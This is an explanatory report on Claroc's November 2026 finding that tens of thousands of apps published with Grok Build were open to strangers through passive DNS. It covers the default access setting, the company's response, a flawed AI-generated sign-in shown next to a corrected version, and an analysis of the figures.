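# Sensitive data exposed in apps built with Grok Build: what Claroc found in November 2026

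## Grok Build, Claroc and the November 2026 report

Grok Build is a feature of the AI assistant Grok that turns a written description into a web app and publishes it. On 10 November 2026 the security company Claroc reported that anyone could open 35,578 of these apps without signing in. Most were games, landing pages and calculators, but about one in ten held internal business or personal data, including confidential sales documents, a hospital group's staff list, employees' passwords and a briefing on an intensive-care patient, according to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026).

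Claroc saw this material without breaking into anything. It documented exposure, meaning that outsiders could reach the data. Nobody knows whether anyone else collected any of it, as Popular AI noted in *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (2026).

### From a typed description to a public address

A user makes an app by describing it in the Grok chat. Grok writes the code and runs the app inside the conversation, where the user can keep asking for changes. *Grok Build on web and mobile* (2026), the launch announcement from the maker, SpaceXAI, gives the example of a driving game that began as a two-sentence request for an endless forest with no missions or timers.

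Such an app can also keep records. When Claroc asked for a contact list as a test, Grok gave the app a database, so the next visitor could see a row that an earlier one had added. The launch announcement lists "connectors", which pull a company's data into live dashboards, and a separate store for the keys that let an app use outside services. An app can also call Grok's models for text, images or voice. Someone with no budget and no programmer can therefore get a customer list or a shift planner running within one chat.

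An app stays private until its creator clicks Publish. It then gets an address ending in grok.me, or the creator can use a domain they already own. The creator also chooses who can open the app, and in the paid account Claroc used, the default was "Anyone with the link". Grok creates a cover picture that appears wherever someone pastes the link, and on the social network X the link appears as a banner with the creator's handle. Creators can also let other people copy and change an app. These features suit a game meant for the public better than a staff roster.

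Benji Taylor announced the builder in a post on X on 28 July 2026, as an early beta only for subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, the most expensive plan. On 19 August the company opened it to every plan, on the web, iPhones and Android. Claroc published its report less than twelve weeks later.

### Three products with one name

"Grok Build" is also the name of a coding tool for programmers that runs in a terminal, a text window where they type commands. A user can export an app from the chat builder to GitHub, a site where programmers keep code, and continue working on it in the terminal tool. Otherwise, the two products are different and meant for different people, but the press has mixed them up. *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers the open apps, but its headline fits the terminal tool better.

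The mix-up is easy to make because the terminal tool had its own privacy scandal. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information*, a security researcher found in July 2026 that the tool was uploading users' entire code repositories (the folders that hold a software project) to the cloud storage of Grok's maker. In one test it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. The company disabled the uploads and then published the tool's code, as Willison recounted in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (2026). The July remedies (deleting stored uploads, switching off retention) did nothing for the open apps, because those apps exposed data to anyone who loaded the page, rather than sending it to the company.

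The third product is Cursor, a coding tool for software developers that SpaceX had bought. By early December 2026 SpaceX had renamed it Grok Build, DevOps.com reported that month, so a December story about "Grok Build" may have nothing to do with the apps on grok.me. From here on, "Grok Build" means the app builder in the chat.

### xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI

Elon Musk founded the company behind Grok in 2023 as xAI. In March 2025 xAI bought the social network X, formerly Twitter, and in February 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over xAI, including X. Gergely wrote in *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* that, in the summer of 2026, xAI was part of SpaceX, Cursor had been acquired, and Cursor had built a Grok-branded model on SpaceX's chips.

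By July 2026 Axios was calling the business SpaceXAI, with Musk as its chief executive, and the builder's launch announcement in August also used that name. A third name, SpaceXSI, appeared in October. It is short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, as the title of SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026) shows. All three names refer to the maker of Grok.

X therefore belongs to the same group as SpaceXSI, so Claroc counted their employees' apps together. Tesla, the carmaker Musk also runs, was not part of either takeover, though it agreed in January 2026 to invest about $2 billion in xAI.

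The October announcement, made less than three weeks before Claroc published, launched a programme for consultants and software firms that help businesses use Grok. More than 130 companies had already joined in early access. Kovar (2026), in *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*, described the programme's aim as getting Grok deployed across whole enterprises. SpaceXSI was by then selling Grok as a tool for work, so work data in Grok-built apps can hardly have been a surprise.

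### Addresses, lookups and sign-ins

Claroc's method depends on how web addresses work. A website has a domain name, such as grok.me. Every app that the builder publishes gets a subdomain, which is a separate address under that domain with an extra name in front, as in name.grok.me.

Before a browser can open name.grok.me, it has to ask a kind of public directory, the Domain Name System (DNS), for the number that computers use to find that site. This request, called a DNS lookup, contains the subdomain but nothing after the next slash. For an address like name.grok.me/roster, the lookup would include "name.grok.me" but not "roster". This difference matters because lookups leave traces.

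Passive DNS companies collect those traces by recording the names they see computers looking up. They put the names into archives that customers can search. DomainTools, which runs one such network, removes duplicates and validates the rest. Security teams use the archives to track phishing sites and the servers that criminals use to control infected machines. The archives are incomplete and can lag by hours. They also hold only names, not page contents, so an app that properly checks its visitors still keeps unauthorized people out even when its name is listed.

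Checking visitors takes two steps that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who a visitor is, and authorization establishes what that visitor may see or change. A hotel clerk authenticates a guest by checking their passport, then authorizes them by handing over a card that opens only their room. A hotel that checked every passport but gave each guest a master key would have authentication without authorization. Similarly, one of Claroc's own test apps had a Google sign-in button, but an account that nobody had invited could read the customer list behind it.

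An open app, in the sense that Claroc's count uses, is one whose first page loads with no sign-in at all.

### Claroc and the first GhostShares report

Claroc sells security services for AI-built apps, so it has a commercial interest in the problem it reports. This matters most for the November report's figures on sensitive data, because Claroc itself judged how sensitive the contents were. Whether a page loads without a sign-in is a yes-or-no question that leaves less room for judgement.

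Three weeks earlier, the company had published a similar study, the first of two it calls GhostShares, about Meta's AI agent Muse. When a user shared a conversation, Muse created a link whose subdomain combined the conversation's title with a random identifier. Opening the link sent both in a DNS lookup. Ofonagoro reported in *One DNS Query Revealed 6,800 Meta Muse Chat Links* (2026) that Claroc used passive DNS to find more than 6,800 shared conversations without guessing any addresses.

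Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta Muse*, described the contents of the conversations more fully. Claroc opened a few hundred of the pages, and most were harmless, such as quotations from small firms and event calendars. Others included a business owner's loan application with the amount, a marketing firm's revenue analysis for its chief executive, and a company's holiday calendar with employees' names. Claroc saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

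Claroc told Meta about its findings on 8 October 2026 and published them on 18 October. Two days later, after the news site Ars Technica asked about them, Meta said it would suspend sharing. In a retest that day, none of 40 links that had previously worked would open. The titles, which can be enough to identify a person, remain in the archives, and Meta has no way to remove them.

Shared AI chats had leaked before that. In late July, conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude appeared in Google's search results, but someone had posted the links to those conversations in public. Cornelißen pointed out that with Muse, one recipient clicking on a privately sent link was enough for a chat to leak. Claroc's summary was that "a hostname is not a secret". A hostname is the full name that a lookup carries, including the subdomain.

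The Grok study applied this idea to apps, where the problem differs in two ways. A shared chat is a finished text, but an app may have a database that people keep adding to for months. Also, Muse let users share only through an open link, while Grok Build also lets creators limit access to invited users or keep everyone else out. Meta could stop the exposure by switching off one feature. But most of the open apps on grok.me were appropriately public, such as games and landing pages, and the problem was that some creators had given staff lists the same open access.

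### How work data gets into home-made apps

People do this partly because the old obstacles have gone. A few years ago, an office worker who wanted a small web tool needed a programmer, a server and usually somebody's permission, and at each stage a person with training might have asked who would be able to open it. Orca Security, a security software vendor, says anyone in an organisation can now ship an app in an afternoon on rented infrastructure, without filing a ticket or telling the security team. Orca sells products that protect against this risk, so it has an incentive to overstate it, but its account is plausible and fits what Claroc found on grok.me.

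These tools also need real data to be useful. A timesheet needs the actual employees, and a sales map needs the actual accounts. People build them to replace a spreadsheet that has become awkward, and they put its contents straight into the app. Someone trained in software would probably have tested the app with made-up records first and checked whether a stranger could open it, but someone without that training may skip both steps because the app works and nobody else seems to know its address.

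Such a person also cannot easily tell whether a sign-in is secure, because the button looks the same either way and the difference is in code that they did not write and probably cannot read. Programmers use the term "vibe coding" for describing software to an AI and accepting the code more or less unread. Researchers have begun to examine the code of apps made this way. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) uses several AI agents to audit the code of real apps for flaws, whereas Claroc loaded the first page and looked at what any visitor would get.

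The pattern is older than Grok Build. In May 2026, more than two months before the builder's beta, the security firm RedAccess published a study of apps made or hosted with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. SOFX's *RedAccess Finds 5,000 Vibe-Coded Apps Leaking Corporate and Medical Data* (2026) reports that the firm found more than 5,000 apps with no authentication. RedAccess had examined 380,000 publicly accessible items, and close to 2,000 appeared to expose real private data. WIRED independently checked several of the apps. The exposed data also included corporate and medical records, so SpaceXSI had a public warning about this kind of product before releasing its own.

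Lack of training does not fully explain the exposures, though. Claroc attributed 24 of the open apps to employees of SpaceXSI and X, which are part of the group that makes Grok Build. Several of those apps held sales and advertising material, which suggests that their creators worked in commercial jobs rather than engineering. Even so, they had closer access than any customer to colleagues who knew how publishing on grok.me worked.

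## How strangers could find and open the apps

### From Publish to a stranger's browser

Suppose Nadia, the office manager of a removals firm, wants to replace the spreadsheet she uses to plan each week's jobs. She describes what she needs, Grok builds a planner in the chat, and she pastes in eleven drivers' mobile numbers and every customer's name, old and new addresses, and moving date. Nadia is fictional, but her planner goes through the same steps as any other app on grok.me.

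Only Nadia can open the planner while it stays in the chat. Her drivers need it on their phones, so she clicks Publish and reaches the access setting. The choices are "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" and "Only you", and the first is already selected, as it was in Claroc's paid account. That seems about right to Nadia, because she plans to send the link to eleven people and assumes "anyone" means only them.

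Grok suggests four random words as a name, as The Hacker News reported, and she accepts them. The planner's address is now something like copper-otter-violin-march.grok.me. She pastes it into the drivers' group chat, one of them taps it, and the driver's phone sends a DNS lookup for the full name. If the lookup crosses a network where a passive DNS company collects data, the name enters that company's archive. The first lookup can come within seconds of the paste, before anyone taps the link, because many messaging services fetch a page to show a preview of it, and Grok makes a cover picture for these previews.

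Some days later, a stranger with an account at the passive DNS company searches for names that end in grok.me and finds Nadia's four-word address in a long list of results. The stranger opens it and the planner loads, showing the drivers' numbers and a calendar of houses that will soon be empty. The stranger didn't have to guess a password or exploit a bug, because Nadia's setting admits anyone who has the link.

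Several precautions would have helped, and some that feel prudent would have done nothing.

| Precaution | When it takes effect | What happens to the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Building with made-up data | Before Nadia clicks Publish | Gets in, but finds nothing real |
| Choosing "Invited users" | At the access setting | Finds the name, but cannot open the planner |
| A default of "Only you" | At the access setting | Cannot open the planner unless Nadia opens it to everyone |
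| A longer or odder name | When the planner gets its subdomain | Gets in, because the lookup contains the whole name |
| Asking the drivers not to forward the link | At the first visit | Gets in, because one driver's visit is enough |
| A sign-in that checks who is on the team | When the page loads | Sees a sign-in page, but no jobs or phone numbers |

Using made-up data only postpones the problem, since the drivers eventually need the real jobs. The access setting offers more protection. When Claroc tried the addresses it had found, a minority of the live apps returned an error code that means the visitor must sign in first, so the closed settings appear to keep strangers off the first page.

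Once the archive has the name, Nadia cannot remove it, and she has no way of knowing it is there. She can still change the access setting of an app that is already online, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Grok Build*, advised creators to do. The address would then stay on the stranger's list but no longer open.

### Guessing a name and looking it up

Nadia's trust in the four words is not foolish. Assume, for illustration, that Grok picks each word from a list of 2,000. The number of possible names is then

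2,000 × 2,000 × 2,000 × 2,000 = 2,000⁴ = 1.6 × 10¹³,

or sixteen trillion. Someone who tried a thousand addresses a second would need about 500 years to get through them all, and on average half that time to hit Nadia's planner.

A stranger who would settle for any app has better odds. About half of the names Claroc found, roughly 20,000, followed the four-word pattern. There are sixteen trillion possible names of that kind, so about one guess in 800 million would succeed. At a thousand guesses a second, a stranger would find an app about every nine days, and it would most likely be a game or a calculator. The time depends heavily on the length of the word list. With a 500-word list, there would be 256 times fewer possible names, and they would find an app about every 50 minutes. But a thousand requests a second for hours is conspicuous, and the company running the site can block it.

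This arithmetic measures how long a search takes for someone who does not know where to look. It no longer matters once a name is in an archive, because one query returns the name, whether it has four words or eight.

A password as hard to guess as the app's address would be more likely to stay secret, because the systems that carry passwords are built to keep them secret, whereas DNS is built to let anyone look up where a name leads. Many browsers now encrypt the lookup as it leaves the device, so the café's Wi-Fi operator can't read it. But the operator of the server that answers the lookup still sees the name and may share it with a passive DNS company.

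### Hiding the secret after the slash

A DNS lookup includes only the part of an address before the slash, so putting the four words after the slash would have kept them out of the lookup. If Nadia's address had been grok.me/copper-otter-violin-march, her driver's phone would have looked up only grok.me, and the archive would have contained nothing that pointed to her planner. The browser would then have sent the rest of the address, called the path, to the site itself over an encrypted connection.

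Subdomains are still useful because a browser keeps the data stored by each hostname separate. If thousands of strangers' apps shared one hostname, a malicious game opened in the driver's browser could read what the removals planner had saved there. A host can give each app its own subdomain and also require a long random string in the path. Strangers could then learn from the archive that an app existed, but they couldn't open it without the string.

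That would close off only one way of finding the page. As Popular AI pointed out, people also forward links and search engines index them, and both reveal the full address, including the path.

Grok's makers had faced this problem before. Januschewsky (2026), in *Grok-Apps offen*, recalled a Forbes report from August 2025 that more than 370,000 shared Grok conversations could be found through Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. Users had pressed a share button without any warning that it made their chats searchable. The conversations included medical questions and at least one password. Search engines exposed those chats, whereas Claroc found the apps through DNS, but the people who shared the chats had assumed, like Nadia, that only those they sent a link to would find it.

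### The dispute over the default

How much of the blame falls on creators like Nadia depends largely on the default setting. SpaceXSI responded to Claroc's findings in a statement to a journalist but did not reply to Claroc, according to Cornelißen. *Grok Build被曝数据暴露* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reported the company as saying that Grok apps stay private until their creators share them, that publishing takes several steps, and that its own employees' accounts start at "Only you".

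Radar Digital's *Grok* (2026) reports that the company disputes that Grok published the apps automatically. Claroc agrees that creators publish on purpose, but objects that extra clicks protect nobody if open access is already selected on the final screen.

SpaceXSI's web pages give Claroc's account some support. The July announcement of the beta, xAI's *Introducing Build Mode* (2026), told users that when an app was ready they could "publish it to a link anyone can open". It also listed "internal utilities" among the things people were building, and suggested sharing an app "with your team or anyone else who needs it". An undated product page from the beta period, xAI's *build mode*, said that "one click publishes it to a live link", which seems to conflict with a publishing process of several steps. The company may have added steps later, or it may count opening the publishing screen, accepting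 a name and confirming as separate steps.

The August announcement that opened the builder to every plan includes a picture of the publishing screen with the access field set to "Anyone with the link". The app in the picture is marked "Not published", so it shows the screen before the creator has confirmed anything. SpaceXAI labels the picture an illustration, so it does not prove what every user saw, but it matches what Claroc found in its own account almost three months later.

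That announcement also says that creators can open an app to "just you, anyone with the link, or the whole internet". This wording implies that the people with the link are a smaller group than the whole internet. Nadia thinks so too, but this is wrong for a subdomain that passive DNS has recorded. The screen that Claroc saw in November had a new "Invited users" option and no "whole internet" option. Basenor's *Grok Adds App Sharing and Access Controls for Builders* (2026), a vendor's blog post and a weak source, dates the change to 20 August, when Grok's account on X announced private, team-shared and public access. If that is right, the builder launched with links that anyone could open and added sharing with a chosen team about three weeks later. An open default may be left over from the beta.

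SpaceXSI's points and Claroc's observation can both be true. An app can be private until its creator publishes it and then open to everyone unless the creator changes a setting. Claroc was also using a customer's paid account, which the company's claim about employees doesn't cover. But Claroc saw the default in only one paid account. Free and business accounts may have had a different default, though the picture in the launch announcement makes it less likely that Claroc's account was a special case.

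If the company's statement is accurate, SpaceXSI made "Only you" the default for its own staff, while at least one paying customer got the open setting.

### What the default implies about the staff apps

That makes it hard to see why 24 staff apps were open before SpaceXSI took them down. Januschewsky, who admits to being no fan of Grok or Musk, sees two possibilities: employees knowingly made their sales data public, or the default was not what the company said. Other explanations are possible.

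The employees may have published their apps before the safer default existed. The press accounts don't include its start date, and the builder had been available for more than three months when Claroc reported its findings. Employees may also have used personal accounts, which would have started with whatever setting customers got. Or they may have made the apps public deliberately, because an open link is the quickest way to show an advertising proposal to an outside client or a page to a new sales hire who may not have a company account yet.

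Each explanation would call for a different remedy. If the safer default came late, SpaceXSI needed to review the apps its staff had already published. If employees used personal accounts, a default for work accounts could not help them, and the company would have had to tell staff to keep its data out of personal accounts.

Deliberate sharing would be harder to prevent, because someone who needs to show a page to an outsider will change a default that keeps it private. The risk then depends on whether that person understands the option they are choosing. For the proposals, at least, I think the most likely explanation is that a salesperson read "Anyone with the link" as "the client I am sending this to". Nadia made the same mistake, but the salesperson worked for the group that wrote the label.

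### What Grok built for Claroc's two tests

The access setting controls who can reach an app. To find out what protection Grok builds into the app itself, Claroc had Grok make two apps with made-up data and published both with the preselected setting, "Anyone with the link".

The contact list had a database but no sign-in, so the researchers could add a row from a private browser window. If Nadia's planner worked the same way, the stranger could not only read it but also move a job to another day or replace a customer's address, which would send a driver to the wrong house.

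A customer list for a four-person sales team looked safer, because it had buttons labelled "Continue with Google" and "Continue with X". The Hacker News reports that Grok added these on its own, while Cornelißen writes that Grok built the team sign-in on request. Possibly the request mentioned a team and Grok inferred the rest. Either way, the code did things in the wrong order. In simplified form:

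```
when a person signs in:
    add the person to the team
    if the person is on the team:
        show the customers
    otherwise:
        refuse
```

The code adds the person to the team before checking whether they are on it, so the last line never runs. This is why an uninvited Google account could read the list. The researchers also used the account to edit one record and delete another.

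A correct version separates joining the team from signing in:

```
when the owner invites a person:
    add the person to the team

when a person asks to read, edit or delete a record:
    if the person has signed in and is on the team:
        allow it
    otherwise:
        refuse
```

The check now comes before every action, and only the owner can add anyone. The check also has to run on the server that holds the data. Popular AI points out that authorization must cover the underlying records as well as the screen. If an app only hides the customer table from outsiders on the screen, someone with modest technical skill can request the records directly.

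The people who use such an app are unlikely to notice the mistake, because the owner and the three colleagues can all sign in and see the customers. The problem appears only when someone signs in with an outsider's account, which a sales team would not naturally test. The faulty order may come from a habit that is correct for shops and forums, which create an account for anyone who signs in for the first time because everyone is welcome to join.

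One customer list is not enough to show how often Grok makes this mistake, and the same request might have produced sound code another time. Claroc altered records only in its own apps, as Radar Digital notes, so nobody knows how many of the other open apps would have let a visitor change data. If the researchers had published the customer list to "Invited users", the uninvited account would presumably have been blocked before any of this code ran.

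### ChatGPT and Meta's Muse

ChatGPT's app builder also gives each app its own subdomain, so these subdomains can end up in passive DNS archives in the same way. But when Claroc's researchers shared an app there, access was set to "Only me" until they changed it. With that setting, a stranger who found the subdomain in an archive could not have opened the app.

A user who overlooks the setting is more likely to find out with ChatGPT's default than with the one Claroc found in Grok Build. If Nadia had built her planner in ChatGPT and overlooked the setting, her drivers would have complained within minutes that the link did not work, and she would have fixed it. With Grok Build's default, the link works for the drivers, so nobody complains and Nadia has no reason to look at the setting again.

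If apps had been closed by default, creators of games and landing pages would have needed one more click to reach their audience. SpaceXSI has a commercial reason to avoid that extra step, because it promotes the builder partly as a way to put games in front of people on X. Still, a customer list left open by mistake can expose other people's private information, which is a more serious harm than the few minutes a creator loses when a game stays closed by mistake.

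Meta's Muse had no closed setting, so Meta suspended sharing altogether after Claroc found the 6,800 shared conversations. In an update about Muse on X on 22 October, David Singleton called the problem a "design flaw" and wrote that "we disabled sharing immediately". Meta had known about the problem for twelve days when it acted, so "immediately" is fair only if counted from when Claroc published.

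### Flaw, leak or unsafe default

Press reports describe the Grok Build exposure in different terms. *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) attributed the leak to a "flaw" in the product. Fadilpašić also described a leak in the headline, but blamed "default options" in the line below.

"Leak" suggests that the data ended up with people who should not have it. It is unknown whether anyone besides Claroc obtained it, so "exposure" is the safer term. Readers could also take "leak" to mean the terminal tool's uploads in July.

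The word "flaw" fits the customer list, where the code contained a check that could never fail. It fits the access setting less well, because "Anyone with the link" did what the label said. Still, Singleton's term "design flaw" is defensible, because the August announcement presented people with the link and the whole internet as separate audiences, and the choice of subdomains undermined that separation from the start.

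"Unsafe default" is the most accurate description of the publishing screen because it identifies the problem as a choice the company made for its users, without implying that the software malfunctioned. However, the default may not have caused every exposure. Claroc could see that an app was open, but not whether its creator had overlooked the setting or chosen it deliberately.

The choice of word also affects what people expect from a fix. Fixing a flaw in an online service usually protects every user at once, but a new default would apply only to apps that creators publish after the change. Nadia's planner would stay open until she or SpaceXSI changed its setting.

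## How many apps were open, and how many held private data

Nobody outside SpaceXSI knows how many apps people have published with Grok Build, so Claroc worked from the names it could find. Popular AI gives Claroc's count at each step.

| Step | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Names found under grok.me | 43,601 | |
| Addresses tried | 43,551 | 99.9% of names found |
| Live apps | 37,571 | 86.3% of addresses tried |
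| Apps that opened without a sign-in | 35,578 | 94.7% of live apps |
| Apps that asked for a sign-in | 1,993 | 5.3% of live apps |

The last two rows add up to 37,571, the total number of live apps, so Claroc put every live app into one group or the other. Dividing the 35,578 open apps by that total gives the best-known percentage, 94.7%.

The remaining 5,980 addresses led to no live app. Archives keep an address after its app is gone, so creators had probably deleted some of these apps. Claroc loaded each first page only once, so this group may also include apps that were briefly failing.

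Some press summaries overstated the figures. 凤凰网's *马斯克自家AI暴露自家机密？* (2026) has the right numbers in the article, but its summary line applies the 94.7% to all 43,551 addresses, which would mean more than 41,000 open apps. The correct share of addresses tried is 81.7%. Cornelißen wrote in a summary that 95% of the apps built and published with Grok were open, though Claroc could test only the apps it had found. Dent wrote that data leaked from "thousands of users", but Claroc counted apps, and one person can publish several.

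"Open" is also a broad category, because this method presumably includes apps whose first page shows everyone the sign-in buttons, like Claroc's test customer list, even if the sign-in works properly. Some of the 35,578 apps may therefore have kept strangers from seeing their records.

### Which apps the lookups miss

Passive DNS archives record lookups, so they miss apps that nobody has visited and are more likely to include apps with more visits. Closed apps probably get fewer visits than open ones, since an app set to "Only you" has a single user. That would make closed apps harder to find and the open share look higher than it is.

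This effect could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people published 100,000 apps and left 70% of them open. Each open app gets ten lookups, each closed app gets one, and each lookup has a 5% chance of entering the archive. An open app then has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of appearing at least once, compared with 5% for a closed app.

| | Open apps | Closed apps |
|---|---|---|
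| Published | 70,000 | 30,000 |
| Chance of entering the archive | 40% | 5% |
| In the archive | about 28,100 | 1,500 |

A researcher who searched this archive would find that 95% of the apps were open, although the true share was 70%. The real gap may be much smaller, because a whole department can visit an invite-only app every day. But nobody can rule out a gap this large without SpaceXSI's own records.

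The bias does not weaken the count itself. Claroc found 35,578 open apps, and any that it missed would only add to the total.

Claroc's estimate of the share of open apps with internal data, however, is probably too low. A popular game with thousands of visits is almost certain to be in an archive, but Nadia's planner, with a dozen users, may not be. If small work tools are harder to find than games, Claroc's sample contains too few of them.

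Claroc may have used other sources of names besides passive DNS. The Hacker News reports that it used "common subdomain discovery methods", and methods other than passive DNS would miss different apps.

### Sorting 35,578 apps

Claroc combined automated screening with manual review, according to Popular AI. Reviewing every open app by hand would take one person about 30 working weeks at two minutes per app. The press accounts do not include the screening rules or error rates.

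The manual review matters because serious material was rare, so even fairly accurate software could be wrong about most of the apps it flagged. If 2% of the open apps, about 710, held such material, and the software caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, it would flag about 640 apps correctly and about 1,740 by mistake. Nearly three in four flags would be wrong.

Invented data is one likely cause of false alarms. A customer list of made-up people, like the one Claroc built for its test, is hard for software to distinguish from a real one. A reviewer can check whether the company exists or the phone numbers follow a suspicious pattern, but will sometimes guess wrong.

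Screening can also miss sensitive data. An app may show its records only after a visitor clicks a button, or keep them in a picture that the software does not read. An app can send sensitive text to the browser in its code without displaying that text, as the timesheet app did with passwords. How much Claroc missed depends on whether its screening covered that code in every app and whether reviewers went beyond the first page.

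### One in ten, 2%, and 650 to 800

Claroc published three easily confused estimates of how many open apps held sensitive material. It estimated that about one in ten open apps (about 3,560) held sensitive or internal information. It rated the material in about 2% of the open apps (about 710) as high or critical in severity. It also estimated that 650 to 800 apps, or 1.8% to 2.2% of the open ones, held private data.

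The figure of 710 apps is near the middle of the 650 to 800 range, so Claroc may have been describing much the same apps in two ways. 凤凰网's examples of the severe 2% also suggest this, because they are mostly personal data: patients' test results, staff lists, firefighters' shifts, job applicants' names and email addresses, and employees' passwords.

The two labels mean different things, though. A sales plan can be damaging to a company without containing anyone's private details, and a job applicant's email address is private but may not rate as high. The press accounts do not give the overlap between the two groups, so adding the figures could count some apps twice. The total would be about 710 apps if the groups were identical, and about 1,360 to 1,510 if they had no app in common.

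The broad group probably includes most of the severe cases. If it includes all of them, about 2,850 apps held internal or personal material that Claroc considered less serious. The figure of about 700 is more useful for assessing the harm than 35,578 or 3,560, but it also depends most on Claroc's judgement.

Claroc could link only a small part of this material to particular organisations. Apart from the 24 staff apps, it identified internal data from 30 organisations, and The Hacker News reports that 26 of them have more than 1,000 employees. This does not show that large organisations are more careless, because a researcher is more likely to recognise a large company's name than a small one's.

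### Whether the range is a margin of error

The range of 650 to 800 looks like a statistical margin of error, which would fit Cornelißen's statement that Claroc extrapolated it from a sample. One way to test this is to calculate what sample size would give that range.

Suppose Claroc picked apps at random from the 35,578, checked each one correctly, and reported a 95% interval. This is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repeated samples. The middle of the range is 725 apps, a share *p* of 2.04%, and the margin *e* is 75 apps, or 0.211%. The standard formula gives the sample size:

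*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *e*²
= 3.84 × 0.0204 × 0.9796 ÷ 0.00211²
≈ 17,000

That formula assumes an unlimited supply of apps. Since 17,000 is nearly half of the total, each app checked also noticeably reduces the number left to guess about. Correcting for this gives

17,000 ÷ (1 + 17,000 ÷ 35,578) ≈ 11,600.

Claroc could have checked 11,600 apps, since five reviewers spending two minutes on each would finish in about two weeks. But in the Muse study, it opened only a few hundred of the shared conversations. If it had checked 300 random Grok apps and found private data in six, the 95% confidence interval for the number of apps with private data would have been roughly 300 to 1,500.

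Screening first could produce a narrow range with much less reading. In the example above, the software flagged about 2,400 apps, of which about 640 were serious. By reading 600 of the flagged apps, chosen at random, reviewers could estimate the number of serious ones to within about 75. That estimate would leave out about 70 serious apps that the software missed. Reviewers would only learn of these if they also read a sample of the apps it had passed.

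The range might also not come from sampling. Reviewers may have counted 650 clear cases and 150 uncertain ones. The press accounts give no sample size, selection method or confidence level, so there is no basis for reading the range as a 95% interval. It is safer to treat it as Claroc's estimate, with an unknown margin of error that could be wider than the range itself.

### What Claroc did not measure

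Claroc could see what a visitor could access, but not who had already visited or copied data. SpaceXSI may be able to tell from its server logs, if it kept them, although a log entry alone would not always show whether a visitor was a stranger or a colleague.

The study also did not measure how many apps let visitors change records, because Claroc tested that only in its own two apps. The researchers say they did not sign in to other people's apps or use any passwords they found. These limits protected the people whose data was exposed, but they mean the figures may leave out some open apps. If an app had the same faulty team sign-in as Claroc's customer list, anyone with a Google account could have signed in, and Claroc would not have known.

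The number of people affected is also unknown, and it varied widely between apps. One app contained a hospital group's list naming more than 3,500 employees, while another contained the intensive-care briefing, which concerned a single patient.

### Claroc's commercial interest

Cornelißen points out that Claroc's report ends with an advertisement for Claroc's services but also discloses its method. Other researchers can therefore repeat the search, though they would not get exactly the same count, because creators add, close and delete apps all the time.

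SpaceXSI could check the count of open apps against its own records. In the parts of its statement that the press reported, the company defended its defaults and publishing steps but did not dispute the count. It also took down all 24 staff apps, which suggests Claroc attributed them correctly.

The severity ratings are more open to influence. A reviewer deciding whether a staff list is "medium" or "high" may lean towards the more alarming rating without meaning to mislead, and the press coverage doesn't give the error rates that would show this. The 2% would be much more convincing if a second group of reviewers, with no commercial interest in the result, rated the same apps without seeing Claroc's ratings and mostly agreed. The press coverage attributes the estimates to Claroc and doesn't mention such a check.

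Claroc reported that most of the open apps were harmless, which a company interested only in alarming people might have played down. Its commercial interest is easier to see in its choice of headline number, because "35,578 open apps" attracts more attention than "about 700 apps with serious material".

### The RedAccess study of four other services

RedAccess's May 2026 study of Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify apps seems to offer a comparison. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), it found 380,000 publicly accessible assets, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. That is 1.3%, compared with the one in ten that Claroc found.

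Two other accounts describe the 5,000 differently. The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026) reports that roughly 5,000 assets looked corporate and that more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. SOFX puts the number that appeared to expose private data at close to 2,000. Both accounts separate this smaller group from the larger group of about 5,000, so Axios may have treated the two groups as one. Using 2,000 as the numerator lowers the rate from 1.3% to 0.5%.

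Even if the numerator were agreed, the comparison would not show that Grok Build is several times worse. RedAccess counted "assets", a looser category than the live apps Claroc counted, and Netlify also hosts ordinary websites built by programmers. If many of the 380,000 assets were public company websites, they would lower the rate without making anyone's data safer. RedAccess also seems to have looked for corporate material first, so it might not have counted a private person's health diary, which Claroc would count as personal data.

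The RedAccess figures include no equivalent of Claroc's 94.7%. RedAccess's total of 380,000 covers only publicly accessible assets. Without a count of the apps that weren't public, nobody can calculate what share of apps on those four services was open.

A fair comparison would need one team to search for apps on all five services in the same way, during the same weeks, and sort them by the same rules.

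## Company documents and staff records in the open apps

The press accounts report no fraud, lost deals or hijacked accounts resulting from the open apps. The harm an outsider could have done with the company documents and staff records varies a great deal from one app to the next.

### What the 24 staff apps held

One of the staff apps held an onboarding plan for a new hire in enterprise sales. According to Januschewsky, the plan was marked confidential and contained the addresses of internal systems. A sales territory map covered 594 "strategic accounts" and their pipeline. There were also eight advertising proposals from X, including one marked confidential and addressed to a US federal agency. Popular AI also mentions advertising campaign reports.

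In sales, an account is a customer or prospective customer, so the 594 accounts are not user logins. A pipeline is the set of deals that salespeople are working on, often listed with each deal's expected value and how close it is to signing. *马斯克Grok泄露自家机密！SpaceX特斯拉工资绩效全曝光，患者隐私也没逃过* (henry, 2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes a SpaceXSI sales tool, probably the same map, that also held information about the internal team.

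The detailed accounts don't support a looser version of the story in which all 24 apps held sales plans. The onboarding plan, the map and the eight proposals would fill ten apps if each had its own, which leaves 14. Some of those held campaign reports, and the press accounts don't itemise the rest. Claroc grouped these apps by who made them, so the rest could include anything an employee might build, even a game.

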